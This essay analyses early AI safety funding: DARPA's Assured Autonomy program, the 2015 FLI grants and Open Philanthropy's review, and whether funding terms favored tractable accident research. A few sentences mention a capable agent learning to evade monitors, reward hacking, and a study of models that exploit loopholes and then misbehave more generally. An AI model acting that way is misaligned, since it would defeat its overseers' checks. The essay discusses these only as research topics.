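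Each step can go wrong. The proof covers the braking, but nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so evidence about the network has to come largely from tests. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let it miss more real problems. The fallback also has to be safe where it is used, since an aircraft can stop on a taxiway but not in the air.

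### Targets and evaluators

DARPA posted its call, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), on 18 August, with proposals due in October. The notice invited short abstracts first, but applicants could submit a full proposal regardless of the feedback they received. In the Future of Life Institute's competition, only invited applicants could submit full proposals.

Teams could apply to develop design tools, monitors or dynamic assurance cases, or to provide the vehicles for testing them. The plan had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. Neema gave example numerical targets for each phase and asked applicants to propose similar ones.

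| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design tools can handle | 20 dimensions | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | 1–2, simple | 2–4, moderately complex | 4–6, highly complex |
| Monitoring overhead | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, compared with 2017 | One-tenth | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

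The dimensions are the quantities that describe a system's state, such as its position, speed and heading. Monitoring overhead is the extra computing and other resources the monitors use. Neema estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials were needed in 2017, so the final target was 10 to 100. A team could meet all these targets and still have an unsafe vehicle if its assurance case omitted an important hazard.

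Organizations that provided the test vehicles also set the challenge problems and evaluated the other teams' tools. DARPA barred them from contracts to develop those tools, so that none would evaluate its own product. They still worked closely with the developers, and some could expect to benefit commercially if the tools worked.

The vehicles and problems had to be unclassified, which probably made it easier for universities to take part. SAIL (2018), a research group at Imperial College London, announced that it had won an award that March.

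### The first-phase demonstrations

After 18 months of research, teams demonstrated their tools on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes all three.

The aircraft demonstration came closest to covering the whole method. UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. worked with Boeing on an aircraft that had to taxi along a centerline and avoid obstacles. Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit uses formal models and specifications to help engineers design and analyze systems that include machine learning, and it can model how those systems behave in uncertain surroundings. The researchers also built an "eyes-closed" safety kernel that detects abnormal inputs during operation and chooses a safe response.

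They tested these tools in a flight simulator and on a small aircraft. In the live test, the monitors detected an obstacle and the aircraft went around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. The test showed that an alarm could trigger a suitable response on a real aircraft, but readers can't judge the system's reliability from DARPA's announcement because it doesn't give the number of runs, missed obstacles or false alarms.

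HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research center on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. The team's software calculated which circumstances could make an AI system behave unsafely, and simulations confirmed that those circumstances did cause unsafe behavior. In the physical test, the vehicle had to follow a planned path around obstacles. It used lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a learned component sorted the measured points into ground and everything else. DARPA reported that this component satisfied mathematical correctness properties and did significantly better than a baseline system, but it did not name the properties or say how large the improvement was.

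HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* promises tools to verify that any autonomous vehicle's guidance algorithms are correct and safe. A proof about sorting lidar points is only part of the evidence needed for that claim, because a vehicle could identify an obstacle correctly and still steer into it.

Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor. The vehicle had to follow a set path without a map of the area. Vanderbilt's ALC software helps engineers train and test learning-enabled components and build assurance cases for them. Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* explains that such work is necessary because training data cannot cover every case.

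The undersea vehicle needed only basic instructions and completed its mission safely, using much less time and energy than before. It also did in one mission what would usually have taken several. Most of the results DARPA reported were therefore improvements in capability. DARPA did not say how much of the test took place in water and how much in simulation.

Neema's original plan, for an imaginary surface ship, had left physical tests until the third phase, so the teams with real vehicles were ahead of that schedule. But DARPA described no test in which a component kept learning during operation, the problem it had emphasized in 2017. The tests mostly showed how a vehicle could deal with obstacles, poor sensor data or an unfamiliar place.

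Neema warned that the technology was not ready for real-world use. The second phase was to make the tools work on larger systems, cover more hazards and cope better with changing environments, and to improve the fallback responses.

### Cost and later results

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for Assured Autonomy in fiscal year 2018, $17.52 million for 2019 and a request for $25.55 million for 2020. The total is about $58.8 million, nearly nine times the total awards of the 2015 competition. The program continued after 2020. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* lists $2.02 million for that contractor's part alone, about six times the largest project grant of 2015.

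DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still listed the program in May 2022 in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). The best available summary of the program's results, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a toolbox released to researchers, a planned release within the Department of Defense, publications, workshops and a competition to verify neural networks. It also credits the program with building a community of researchers and practitioners in AI safety. The tools and the competition could stay useful after the contracts ended, but they don't show whether vehicles became safer. DARPA does not appear to have published a final evaluation against the program's 2017 targets.

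In June 2022 DARPA called for proposals for a new program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which would combine machine learning with explicit logical rules. According to Space Daily's *DARPA's ANSR to Improving Trustworthy AI* (2022), the agency's reason was that high levels of autonomy "still remain elusive" despite better learning algorithms and assurance technology. This suggests that DARPA did not consider the problem solved, although an agency starting a program has reason to stress what earlier ones left undone.

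### Defense contracts and philanthropic grants

DARPA's terms differed from those of the 2015 competition and of Open Philanthropy's grants to professors, such as Percy Liang's at Stanford.

| Term | Assured Autonomy | 2015 competition | Liang's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Evaluators set challenge problems | Applicant proposed a project | Agenda stayed relatively open |
| Progress checks | Demonstration in each phase and numerical targets | Annual reports | Discussions about every six months |
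| Judges of progress | Organizations with test vehicles | Future of Life Institute | Open Philanthropy and its advisors |

Results are harder to fake in a demonstration than in an annual report, because everyone present can see if an aircraft hits an obstacle. DARPA's contractors also had access to military vehicles, which few professors could have bought with a philanthropic grant. In return, the contractors had to make their tools work with other teams' software and on problems that someone else had chosen. A grant like Liang's would have better suited a mathematician who wanted to spend three years finding out whether the approach was mistaken.

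DARPA can be more flexible than its schedules suggest. The Congressional Research Service report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes an agency that tolerates failure and gives its program managers, who serve limited terms, wide freedom to take risks. Open Philanthropy gave its program officers similar discretion, but a DARPA manager still has to justify a project by its usefulness to the military.

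### Problems with a list of hazards

Contracts like these suit problems where engineers can list the hazards in advance and measure whether the system avoids them. For a taxiing aircraft, the hazards include obstacles, drifting off the centerline and a blocked camera. Distributional shift and safe exploration, two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", fit well. Engineers can test how a system handles distributional shift by changing the weather or the camera, and they can test safe exploration by setting limits that a vehicle must never cross while learning. Monitors can also catch some unlisted hazards if those hazards produce unusual sensor data.

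The terms suit the other three problems less well. Negative side effects are too varied to list, and reward hacking starts from a wrong specification, which a proof cannot correct. Scalable oversight deals with results that people can rarely check, so a demonstration with a clear pass or fail is hard to design. A capable agent might also learn to evade the monitors, just as it might learn to evade the trip wires in "Concrete Problems".

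The program partly addressed deliberate attacks. Neema promised safety in "adversarial environments" in his briefing, and SRI built a tool to make AI systems more resistant to attack. Noise on a camera feed can come from an enemy or from a faulty cable. But assurance does little against misuse by a vehicle's operator, because a vehicle that safely carries out a criminal's orders would pass every test in the program.

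The program was least suited to addressing rivalry between states, and its success could make that rivalry more dangerous. DARPA wanted its tools to let the military deploy autonomous systems "more rapidly and efficiently". Safer vehicles should mean fewer accidents, but a rival army that sees them enter service may rush to deploy its own with less testing. Challenge problems on an airfield could not measure that effect. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* found gaps in the Pentagon's funding for basic AI research and for AI unrelated to autonomy, so researchers who wanted to study such questions or basic AI theory had fewer sources of funding there.

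## Measuring what the early grants achieved

By the end of 2016, a year and a half after the awards, grantees of the 2015 program had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or attended 87 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). Open Philanthropy repeated both figures in its April 2017 review as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered the subject. Neither figure measures how much of this activity would have happened without the grants.

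### Problems with counting papers and workshops

The annual report lists 42 papers and matches 41 of them to grantees. Those 41 papers came from 18 of the 37 awards. Benja Fallenstein's award at MIRI had the most, with six, while the $1.5 million policy center had two. The other 19 awards had none, including the four for education.

Ranking the awards this way would seriously underrate Paul Christiano's award. He has no paper on the list, but the award helped pay for his work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", probably the most influential paper that any of this money supported.

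The Future of Life Institute's web page has a slightly longer list, with 43 publications. It includes a working paper, two preprints and two technical reports, one of them from 2013, so either the matching total is a coincidence or some of the publications described as "peer-reviewed" were not. The list also includes a planning method by Bai and Russell that lets agents look further ahead, which seems closer to capability research than safety research.

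Most projects were due to start by September 2015, but at least five of the papers appeared at conferences in January and February 2016. Researchers usually submit conference papers several months ahead, so they had probably done much of the work for these papers before they could spend any grant money.

Grantees' attendance at events is even weaker evidence of what the grants achieved. The institute's list of these events includes panels at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a lecture at the physics laboratory CERN and two workshops on blockchains. Three of the talks on the list took place in April and June 2015, before the institute announced the awards. The grants did pay directly for 15 workshops and five courses, which are easier to credit to the program.

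### Following people instead

Counting the people who moved into AI safety would be a better test of field-building. A funder would want to know what each person worked on before the grant, what brought them to AI safety and whether they were still working on it years later.

One of the five courses was a Berkeley graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016. It appears to be the course that interested Jaime Fernández Fisac, later a Princeton professor, in the subject. If so, it may have done more for the field than several of the papers.

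Other connections are harder to interpret. In June 2016 Jan Leike and David Krueger attended a grant-funded workshop at MIRI on how to specify preferences, and in 2018 they co-wrote DeepMind's agenda on reward modeling. But Leike was already working on AI safety at FHI, and the two could easily have met elsewhere.

As with the AI fellowship, the best comparison group would be the applicants who narrowly missed out, here about 38 finalists. Suppose that 60% of the winners and 40% of the other finalists were doing safety research three years later. The gap of 20 percentage points would suggest that about seven of the 37 winning teams were doing safety research because of the program. But with groups this small, the margin of error is about 22 points, so chance alone could explain the gap. Researchers could also include the 225 or so applicants rejected in the first round, but reviewers had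 judged their proposals weaker, so those applicants might have done less safety research even with a grant.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed the program when many of its three-year projects were about halfway through. It sorted some of the awards into groups.

| Group | Awards | Open Philanthropy's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Best for field growth | 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
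| Other promising projects | 9 | Might have funded them itself; unlikely to have happened without the program |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Probably would not have funded them; some might have happened anyway |
| Effective altruism | 8 | Recipients somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program | 2 | Likely to be valuable; later funded both itself |

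The groups may overlap, since some of the policy researchers also belonged to the effective altruism movement. Even without overlap, the groups cover only 29 awards, so at least eight have no published judgment.

The first two groups contain 13 projects, about a third of the total. Dividing the program's whole $6.7 million among them gives about $516,000 each, nearly three times the average award. This method is harsh because it treats the other 24 projects as worthless.

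Daniel Dewey judged which projects were promising, but he had low confidence in his answers because he had not studied the projects in depth. He had also helped run the competition, and Future of Life Institute staff read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy left out most project names to protect the researchers' reputations, but this prevents outsiders from comparing its judgments with later results. It could have named the projects after the grants ended, when criticism would have done less damage.

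The judgment on policy also reflects Open Philanthropy's own priorities. A funder focused on transformative AI might not choose to support a study of weapons law, even an excellent one. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute another $100,000, mainly to run a new call for proposals, this time for technical research.

### The cost of each added project

About eight projects were below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to give $1,186,000. From their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The simplest estimate is

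$1,186,000 / 8 = $148,250 per added project.

The answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Projects counted | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|
| All eight depended on the gift | 8 | $148,250 |
| Only those that went fairly well count | 6 | $197,667 |
| The panel would have funded four anyway by cutting other budgets | 4 | $296,500 |
| As above, and three of the remaining four went fairly well | 3 | $395,333 |

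The last two rows are hypothetical. Open Philanthropy thought such cuts were plausible but did not estimate how many projects the cuts would have saved. The table also omits the benefit to teams whose budgets the gift protected.

The true cost is higher because it includes staff time. Howie Lempel thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. GiveWell had also thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects could have found funding elsewhere, in which case the gift added fewer than eight projects.

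Open Philanthropy also claims credit for the four winning projects that Dario Amodei helped into the second round. Counting them separately would give 12 projects at about $99,000 each. But the panel had a limited budget, so those four probably displaced other proposals. Amodei's contribution would then be the difference in quality between the four projects and the proposals they displaced.

Even at $296,500, an added project cost less than one average year of Percy Liang's later grant at Stanford. The gift was therefore cheap by Open Philanthropy's later standards, if the projects were of similar quality. Open Philanthropy judged the projects using reports from the grantees, who had an interest in describing their work favorably.

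### Relabeled research

The main concern in the review, and a growing one for Open Philanthropy, was that researchers would name a safety problem in their proposals but continue work they would have done anyway. The 2015 call had ruled out such proposals, but reviewers could judge only what applicants promised.

André Platzer's award shows how hard such cases are to judge. He received $200,000 to extend KeYmaera, his software for proving that cars, aircraft and other machines are safe, to systems that include AI. He had already used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, as he disclosed in his project summary. The 2016 list includes one paper from his project, which presents a logic for proofs that other software can check independently. The paper may have been a necessary step toward verifying AI systems or just the next one in an existing research program, and its subject alone is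 not enough to tell which.

Small budgets probably made it more common for researchers to relabel existing work as safety research. A professor with about $60,000 a year, the average for many of the three-year projects, cannot easily hire someone to start a new line of work, so the natural choice is to add to an existing one. The Future of Life Institute also had to pay multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan and to get university approval for new staff.

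A small grant could make more difference outside a university. AI Impacts had no established laboratory whose ordinary work could absorb the money, and Grace's award, together with $8,700 from FHI, was enough to fund a part-time researcher there until September 2016.

A funder could look for relabeling in several ways:

- Before the award, ask applicants which papers they expect to write in the next two years without it, and compare the list with what they publish.
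- Give an expert papers from before and after the award, with the dates and acknowledgments removed. If she can't tell which are which, the money probably changed little.
- Check whether anyone new joined the project or an existing researcher spent more time on it.
- See what happens when the proposed method fails. A researcher who cares about the safety problem will try another method, while one who is continuing old work will take the method to another problem.

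Judging a grant by whether the researcher changed subject can be unfair, because an expert in verification, for example, may already have the right tool for safety work. Requiring a complete change of subject would reward novelty over competence. A better question is whether the grant led the researcher to do more safety work, or to do it sooner, even if the methods stayed the same.

### Grantees ten years later

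Several grantees still had an influence on AI safety a decade after the awards.

| Grantee | Award in 2015 | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | $342,727 | Founded CHAI, which held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026 |
| Owain Evans | About $227,000 | In 2025, director of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley |
| Long Ouyang | About $100,000 | Joined OpenAI and led a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions |
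| Paul Christiano | About $50,000 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, then led AI safety work at a US government institute |
| Nick Bostrom | $1,500,000 for a center | FHI, where the center was partly based, closed in 2024 |

AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in the field, links Christiano to ten organizations and Bostrom and Russell to seven each. All three appear central by this count, but they were already committed to the subject when they applied. Their later careers are therefore better evidence that the panel recognized committed people than that the awards made them committed.

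Ouyang's case is more suggestive. Seven years after proposing software that would infer what a programmer meant, he was helping language models do what users asked. But OpenAI gave him the models and the training method. His award may have encouraged an interest he already had.

Evans's subject changed more than his goal. His 2015 project aimed to infer what people want from their inconsistent choices. He lists a September 2025 paper on how a language model that learns to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks can start to misbehave more generally. Nobody could have proposed that experiment in 2015, because no suitable model existed. If his award mattered in the long run, it probably did so by helping to keep him in the field.

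These five are easy to follow because they are well known. Someone who wrote one safety paper and returned to her old subject would be much harder to notice, so a fair study would need to trace all 37 lead researchers. It would also need historians with no stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy were reporting on their own program, and Anders Sandberg worked at FHI before he wrote its history.

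### Early and recent funding

The 2015 awards came to about $2.2 million a year over three years. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, puts philanthropic spending on AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, about 50 times as much. The recent figure is secondhand and may cover a wider range of work, but neither problem could account for the whole increase.

Governments had outspent the 2015 program much earlier. DARPA's budgets for Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy totaled about $132 million through fiscal year 2020, nearly 20 times the 2015 awards. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, although that money also paid for testing companies' models.

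This growth does not show that the early grants attracted the later money. The clearest link to a public agency is Russell's influence at the National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy understood that a program director there had contacted him partly because of the 2015 open letter. But the letter came before the grants, and Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the competition had contributed.

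Recent programs also seem to recruit people more cheaply. *Field Building Analysis* gives a cost of $5,000 to $40,000 per career change, depending on the program. These programs recruit for a field that now has employers, salaries and public attention, all of which were scarce in 2015. Like the early counts, their figures include some people who would have changed careers anyway.

### Separating the grants from AI progress

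Between 2015 and 2025, AI went from playing Atari games to writing software and holding conversations with hundreds of millions of people. This progress alone would have drawn many researchers and donors to AI safety.

The timing of growth in policy work fits this explanation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 489 full-time workers at 45 organizations in policy, governance and advocacy. Their number appears to rise faster from around 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and eight years after the first awards. However, a straight line also fits the 2010 to 2025 figures well, so the acceleration may not be real. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300, but some may have added a fashionable label to existing work.

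The value of an early grant depends on how the field grows. Suppose early funding brought all later growth in policy work forward by one year. If the field grows by 30% a year, the rate in *Field Building Analysis*, then without that head start it would have had 376 workers in 2025, 113 fewer than it did. If it has instead added the same number of people each year since 2010, it would have had only about 33 fewer. Early grants therefore achieve much more if each researcher recruits others. But if public alarm and company hiring determine the size of the field, a head start may eventually make no difference.

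Research on adversarial examples offers a rough comparison, since only one small award in the 2015 program was mainly about deliberate attacks on learning systems. Machine learning researchers have still written thousands of papers on such attacks, because the problem was striking, easy to test and relevant to systems they were already building. AI progress and ordinary academic competition could therefore build a field with little help from safety donors. Value alignment had fewer of these advantages in 2015, so the grants are more likely to have made a difference there.

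## Did the funding terms favor tractable accident problems?

Accident research received 62% of the money in the 2015 competition, and most of the professors whom Open Philanthropy later funded also worked on accidents. A critic might conclude that the funders' terms pushed the field toward accidents. This criticism combines two independent claims. The first is that the terms favored tractable problems over speculative ones, where progress might take decades or the results might never matter. The second is that the terms favored accidents over misuse and structural risk.

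### Speculative work and types of risk

The awards and publications listed by the Future of Life Institute include both tractable and speculative work on each type of risk.

| Type of risk | More tractable | More speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Dietterich's methods for noticing unfamiliar situations | Fallenstein's models of agents smarter than people |
| Misuse | Rubinstein's software for finding weaknesses in learning systems | Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper on how someone could create a malevolent AI |
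| Structural | Wellman's simulations of automated trading | Bostrom's report on the strategic effects of openness in AI development |

Wellman could study a structural risk with ordinary methods because software already did most of the trading in many financial assets. Tractability alone would have given a funder little reason to prefer Dietterich's project to Wellman's or Rubinstein's, and a funder interested only in accidents would have had no reason to avoid Fallenstein's.

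### The argument that the terms caused a bias

The argument has four premises:

1. Under the terms, reviewers gave credit for feasibility, credentials and early results.
2. Accident problems met these standards better than misuse or structural risk did.
3. The awards followed the standards.
4. The awards influenced what the field worked on afterward.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 75% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the argument only about a 32% chance.

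Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute in 2015 had to consider feasibility and the team's qualifications, and the institute asked applicants to list the results they expected each year. Finalists also had to name three referees and explain how the project fit into their current research program, according to the institute's call. An established professor could do both more easily than an independent researcher. But a close fit with existing research could count against an applicant, because the institute refused to pay for old work under a new name.

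### Counting feasibility twice

A hypothetical example shows how such criteria could hurt speculative research. Proposal A has a 60% chance of success and an importance of 1, while Proposal B has a 2% chance and an importance of 50. A reviewer multiplies each proposal's chance of success by its importance, then multiplies by the chance of success again to account for feasibility.

| Proposal | Likelihood × importance | After scoring feasibility again |
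|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
| B | 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.02 = 0.02 |

B has the higher expected value, but it scores far below A if the reviewer counts feasibility twice. A much lighter second penalty would also put A ahead. If the reviewer multiplies expected value by the chance of success raised to a power k, where 0 means no second penalty and 1 means a full one, A overtakes B when k passes about 0.15.

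The 2015 call listed feasibility separately from the product of likelihood and importance, but the institute published no formula for combining them. The example therefore shows a danger in the criteria, but nobody outside the panel knows whether it affected the reviewers' decisions.

Much also depends on how reviewers interpreted "feasibility." The institute asked whether the research was feasible in the given time. A reviewer could take this to mean the chance of getting a result at all, which is different from the chance that the result would make AI safer. Suppose the two proposals' chances of success break down as follows.

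| Proposal | Chance of a result | Chance that the result helps | Likelihood × importance | After scoring feasibility again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| B | 50% | 4% | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.50 = 0.50 |

B now ranks first under both methods. On this reading, the criterion mainly hurts projects that may produce nothing, such as a search for an algorithm that may not exist, and does less harm to projects whose relevance is doubtful. MIRI's research was mostly of doubtful relevance, because its mathematicians could prove theorems fairly quickly but nobody knew whether the theorems would apply to real systems.

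Reviewers could also have disadvantaged B without counting anything twice. If a reviewer puts B's chance of success at 1% instead of 2%, its expected value falls to 0.5 and A scores higher. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance for research on machines that don't exist yet. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of safety papers from company laboratories, notes that it is hard to predict which research will succeed. A cautious reviewer who rounds small chances down will therefore favor tractable projects under almost any scoring rule.

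### Did accident problems meet the standards better?

Many accident problems suited a three-year grant. Dietterich's team could test its detectors from the start, and Veloso's team could study whether people understood a robot's explanation of its route.

Some misuse problems suited a grant as well as accident problems did. Rubinstein treated an attack on a learning system as an optimization problem. His software would make a series of small changes to an input, each in the direction that most increases the system's error, while keeping the total change within set limits. It could also search for training data that would corrupt the system. He promised usable software, as clear a deliverable as any in the program.

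Some problems in structural risk were tractable too. David Parkes planned to apply mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules under which self-interested behavior leads to a good overall result. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Parkes wanted similar rules for large numbers of AI systems with different owners. Such rules can be tested in simulation long before the systems exist.

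Rivalry between states was much harder to study, as Amodei had suggested in 2015. Researchers cannot run an arms race twice with different policies, and governments keep much of the evidence secret. Researchers also could not test the misuse of AI far beyond the systems of 2015, because no such AI existed. The premise is therefore true of the largest misuse and structural risks, but false of several smaller ones that received little money anyway.

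MIRI's output is evidence that requiring early deliverables did not keep speculative work out. Fallenstein's award led to more papers by the end of 2016 than any other in the program. A theorist can often publish within a year, while an engineer may need that long to build a robot worth testing. Deep learning was the most productive method of the time but received only 2% of the money, which suggests that the terms did not simply favor fast progress.

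### Did the awards follow the terms?

The 2015 call also favored speculative work in some respects. It prioritized research relevant to far more capable AI and was open to high-risk projects. An expected 20% of the funding was for policy, where few projects would have been easy to test.

The awards partly reflect this. Judging by their published summaries, nine of the 37 were mainly about machines with human-level or greater intelligence. These nine awards, to Bostrom, Fallenstein, Steunebrink, Herd, Kumar, Cotton-Barratt, Baum, Grace and Selman, totaled about $2.4 million, or 35% of the money awarded. Including the awards to Russell, Christiano and Weller, whose projects dealt with such machines less directly, would raise the share to 42%.

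Most of that money went to Bostrom's center. Excluding the center's award, the other eight made up about 17% of the remaining funding. They averaged about $110,000, compared with about $160,000 for the other project grants. The panel may have been more willing to spend heavily on tractable work, or theorists and small institutes may have asked for less, as Grace probably did when she requested money for part-time research.

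The center is also good evidence that the program did not ignore misuse and structural risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of the center's workshops, held at Oxford, covered geopolitical strategy and government involvement along with technical problems of control. Another covered international governance and surveillance, and its participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda and in global security. But the program had few policy researchers outside this one center at two universities, so if the center's staff had lost interest in surveillance, few others could have taken it up.

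The Future of Life Institute narrowed its terms in 2018. In its call for the program's second round, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, it asked mainly for technical research, whereas the 2015 call had reserved a rough share for policy and another for law, ethics and economics. The change is stronger evidence of a preference for technical work than anything in the 2015 criteria, although technical research can address misuse as well as accidents.

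Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are also evidence that it did not strongly prefer tractable work. By the end of 2017 it had given MIRI $4.25 million, about four-fifths of the $5.2 million it had given the professors at Stanford, Montreal and Berkeley. But reviewers' doubts had limited the first MIRI grant to $500,000, and MIRI received most of the money only after an outside expert praised one of its results.

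### Comparing funders with different terms

If detailed terms caused the concentration on accidents, funders with looser terms should have supported more work on other risks.

| Source of money | Terms | Speculative work | Main type of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 competition | Published criteria and annual reports | 35% of awards by value | Accidents |
| Open Philanthropy's early research grants | Broad freedom to change direction | MIRI's grants | Accidents |
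| DARPA's two programs | Contracts with demonstrations or user tests | Almost none | Accidents |
| DeepMind salaries | No grant application | Theory of ideal agents | Accidents |

The amount of speculative work varied with the funding terms. DARPA, which had the strictest terms, funded almost none, and its Assured Autonomy milestones suited hazards that engineers could list and test. But accidents were the top priority everywhere, even at DeepMind, where researchers did not have to satisfy a grant panel. MIRI and FHI had also concentrated on accidents before the 2015 call existed. This comparison is weak evidence because it has only four cases and several researchers moved between them. It does suggest that the terms affected how speculative the research was, but that the focus on accidents came mainly from something else.

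### Who applied?

The simplest alternative explanation is that most applicants wanted to study accidents. Twenty-six of the 37 awards went to accident research. If 210 of the roughly 300 applicants had proposed it, their success rate would have been about 12%, the same as for everyone else. If only 180 had, the rates would have been 14% for accident proposals and 9% for the rest. Chance alone could produce a gap that size, even though it would look like a preference for accident research.

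The proposals would settle this, but they are confidential. Even if the panel was neutral, the terms could still have affected who applied. A political scientist, for example, may have seen that most of the money was for computer science and decided not to apply. Measuring that effect would have required asking researchers who saw the call and did not apply.

### What could researchers publish?

Academics also choose problems that lead to publications. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behavior. Academics can do this work without the largest models and can readily publish it. These incentives would have favored tractable technical work even if the donors had set no criteria.

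Journals might not be a separate explanation from funding, though. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a claim that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can print. If so, money influenced the journals as well as the grants. But the claim is about the computing industry in general, and the safety donors of 2015 were far too small to control what machine learning conferences accepted. Companies that sold AI products had much more money and many more authors.

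### What did the reviewers believe?

Leading AI researchers had said they preferred practical work years before the competition. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, held a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, one subgroup was skeptical of an intelligence explosion but thought more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. Reviewers with similar views would have favored Dietterich's project over Fallenstein's regardless of the written criteria.

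According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy itself was particularly interested in transparency, robustness to changes of context, calibrated uncertainty and general forecasting. The first three are mostly technical defenses against accidents. Open Philanthropy held these preferences with low confidence and was glad that the program funded a wide range of approaches.

Open Philanthropy also guessed that technical research was less likely than work in policy, law or social science to lead to premature regulation, which gave it another reason to prefer technical projects. In the same review, it listed the relative size of the risks from misuse and loss of control as a question for further study, so it had not concluded that accidents were the greater danger.

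### What could researchers test in 2015?

Systems of the time were good at recognizing images and playing simple games. Researchers could watch an agent exploit its reward in a game, but they could not measure how much a language model would help a criminal write malicious software, because no model could yet help with that. OpenAI released its first GPT language model in 2018. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that training such a model then took only a handful of processors, which a university could afford. A lack of ideas was therefore a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

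This explains why grantees did not study misuse of advanced language models, but not why so few studied attacks on ordinary classifiers, surveillance software or trading programs, all of which existed. Computer security researchers were already working on some of these problems with money from DARPA and others, and the institute had told applicants to seek conventional funding for conventional work. The small number of misuse awards may therefore partly reflect a sensible division of labor.

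### Did the awards shape the field?

Open Philanthropy believed the 2015 competition had prompted researchers in neighboring fields to think about safety, made the subject more respectable and opened new lines of research, though it did not know how large these effects were. It thought its own contribution had probably added only a little to them, since the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

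Later research is broadly consistent with the awards having had an effect. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 papers on AI safety with those of 1,770 on AI ethics. It found that safety researchers mainly tried to anticipate and reduce risks from AI capabilities, while ethics researchers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

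The comparison cannot show that early grants caused this difference. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected many of the safety papers from selected organizations, including CHAI, FHI, MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. Early donors had supported several of these organizations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out blog posts, where safety researchers discuss much of their newest and most speculative work. A different sample could have made the field look less focused on tractable problems or accidents.

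A more serious problem is that the same people were involved at every stage. Amodei and Christiano helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", advised Open Philanthropy and worked at a laboratory it funded. If they already thought accidents were the most promising subject, their views would explain the agenda, the grants and the later research, and the grants' written terms would have made very little difference.

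### The case for tractable accident research

Karnofsky valued tractable projects partly because they train people who can later work on harder problems. Amodei and his coauthors on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expected the problems of existing systems to recur in more powerful ones. Researchers who work on these problems also learn from their mistakes within months, whereas researchers developing a theory of superintelligence might rely on a bad assumption for ten years before noticing.

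Owen Cotton-Barratt received one of the 2015 awards to study the choice between near-term and long-term problems. His summary, on the Future of Life Institute's list, gives two reasons to work on near-term problems. People are better at solving problems close at hand, which he calls "near-sightedness", and they have to solve urgent problems now or not at all, while distant ones can wait until more researchers are available. He planned to estimate how these advantages compare with the possibly greater importance of long-term work.

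His model also allowed for diminishing returns, which weaken the case for concentrating on one type of risk. The 2015 program gave accident research about 17.6 times as much money as misuse research. If the value of research grows with the square root of spending, both risks are equally important and tractable, and nobody else funds either, the next dollar would do about four times as much good if spent on misuse research. A defender of the awards has to reject one of these assumptions. The most doubtful is that nobody else was funding either risk, given the existing money for computer security.

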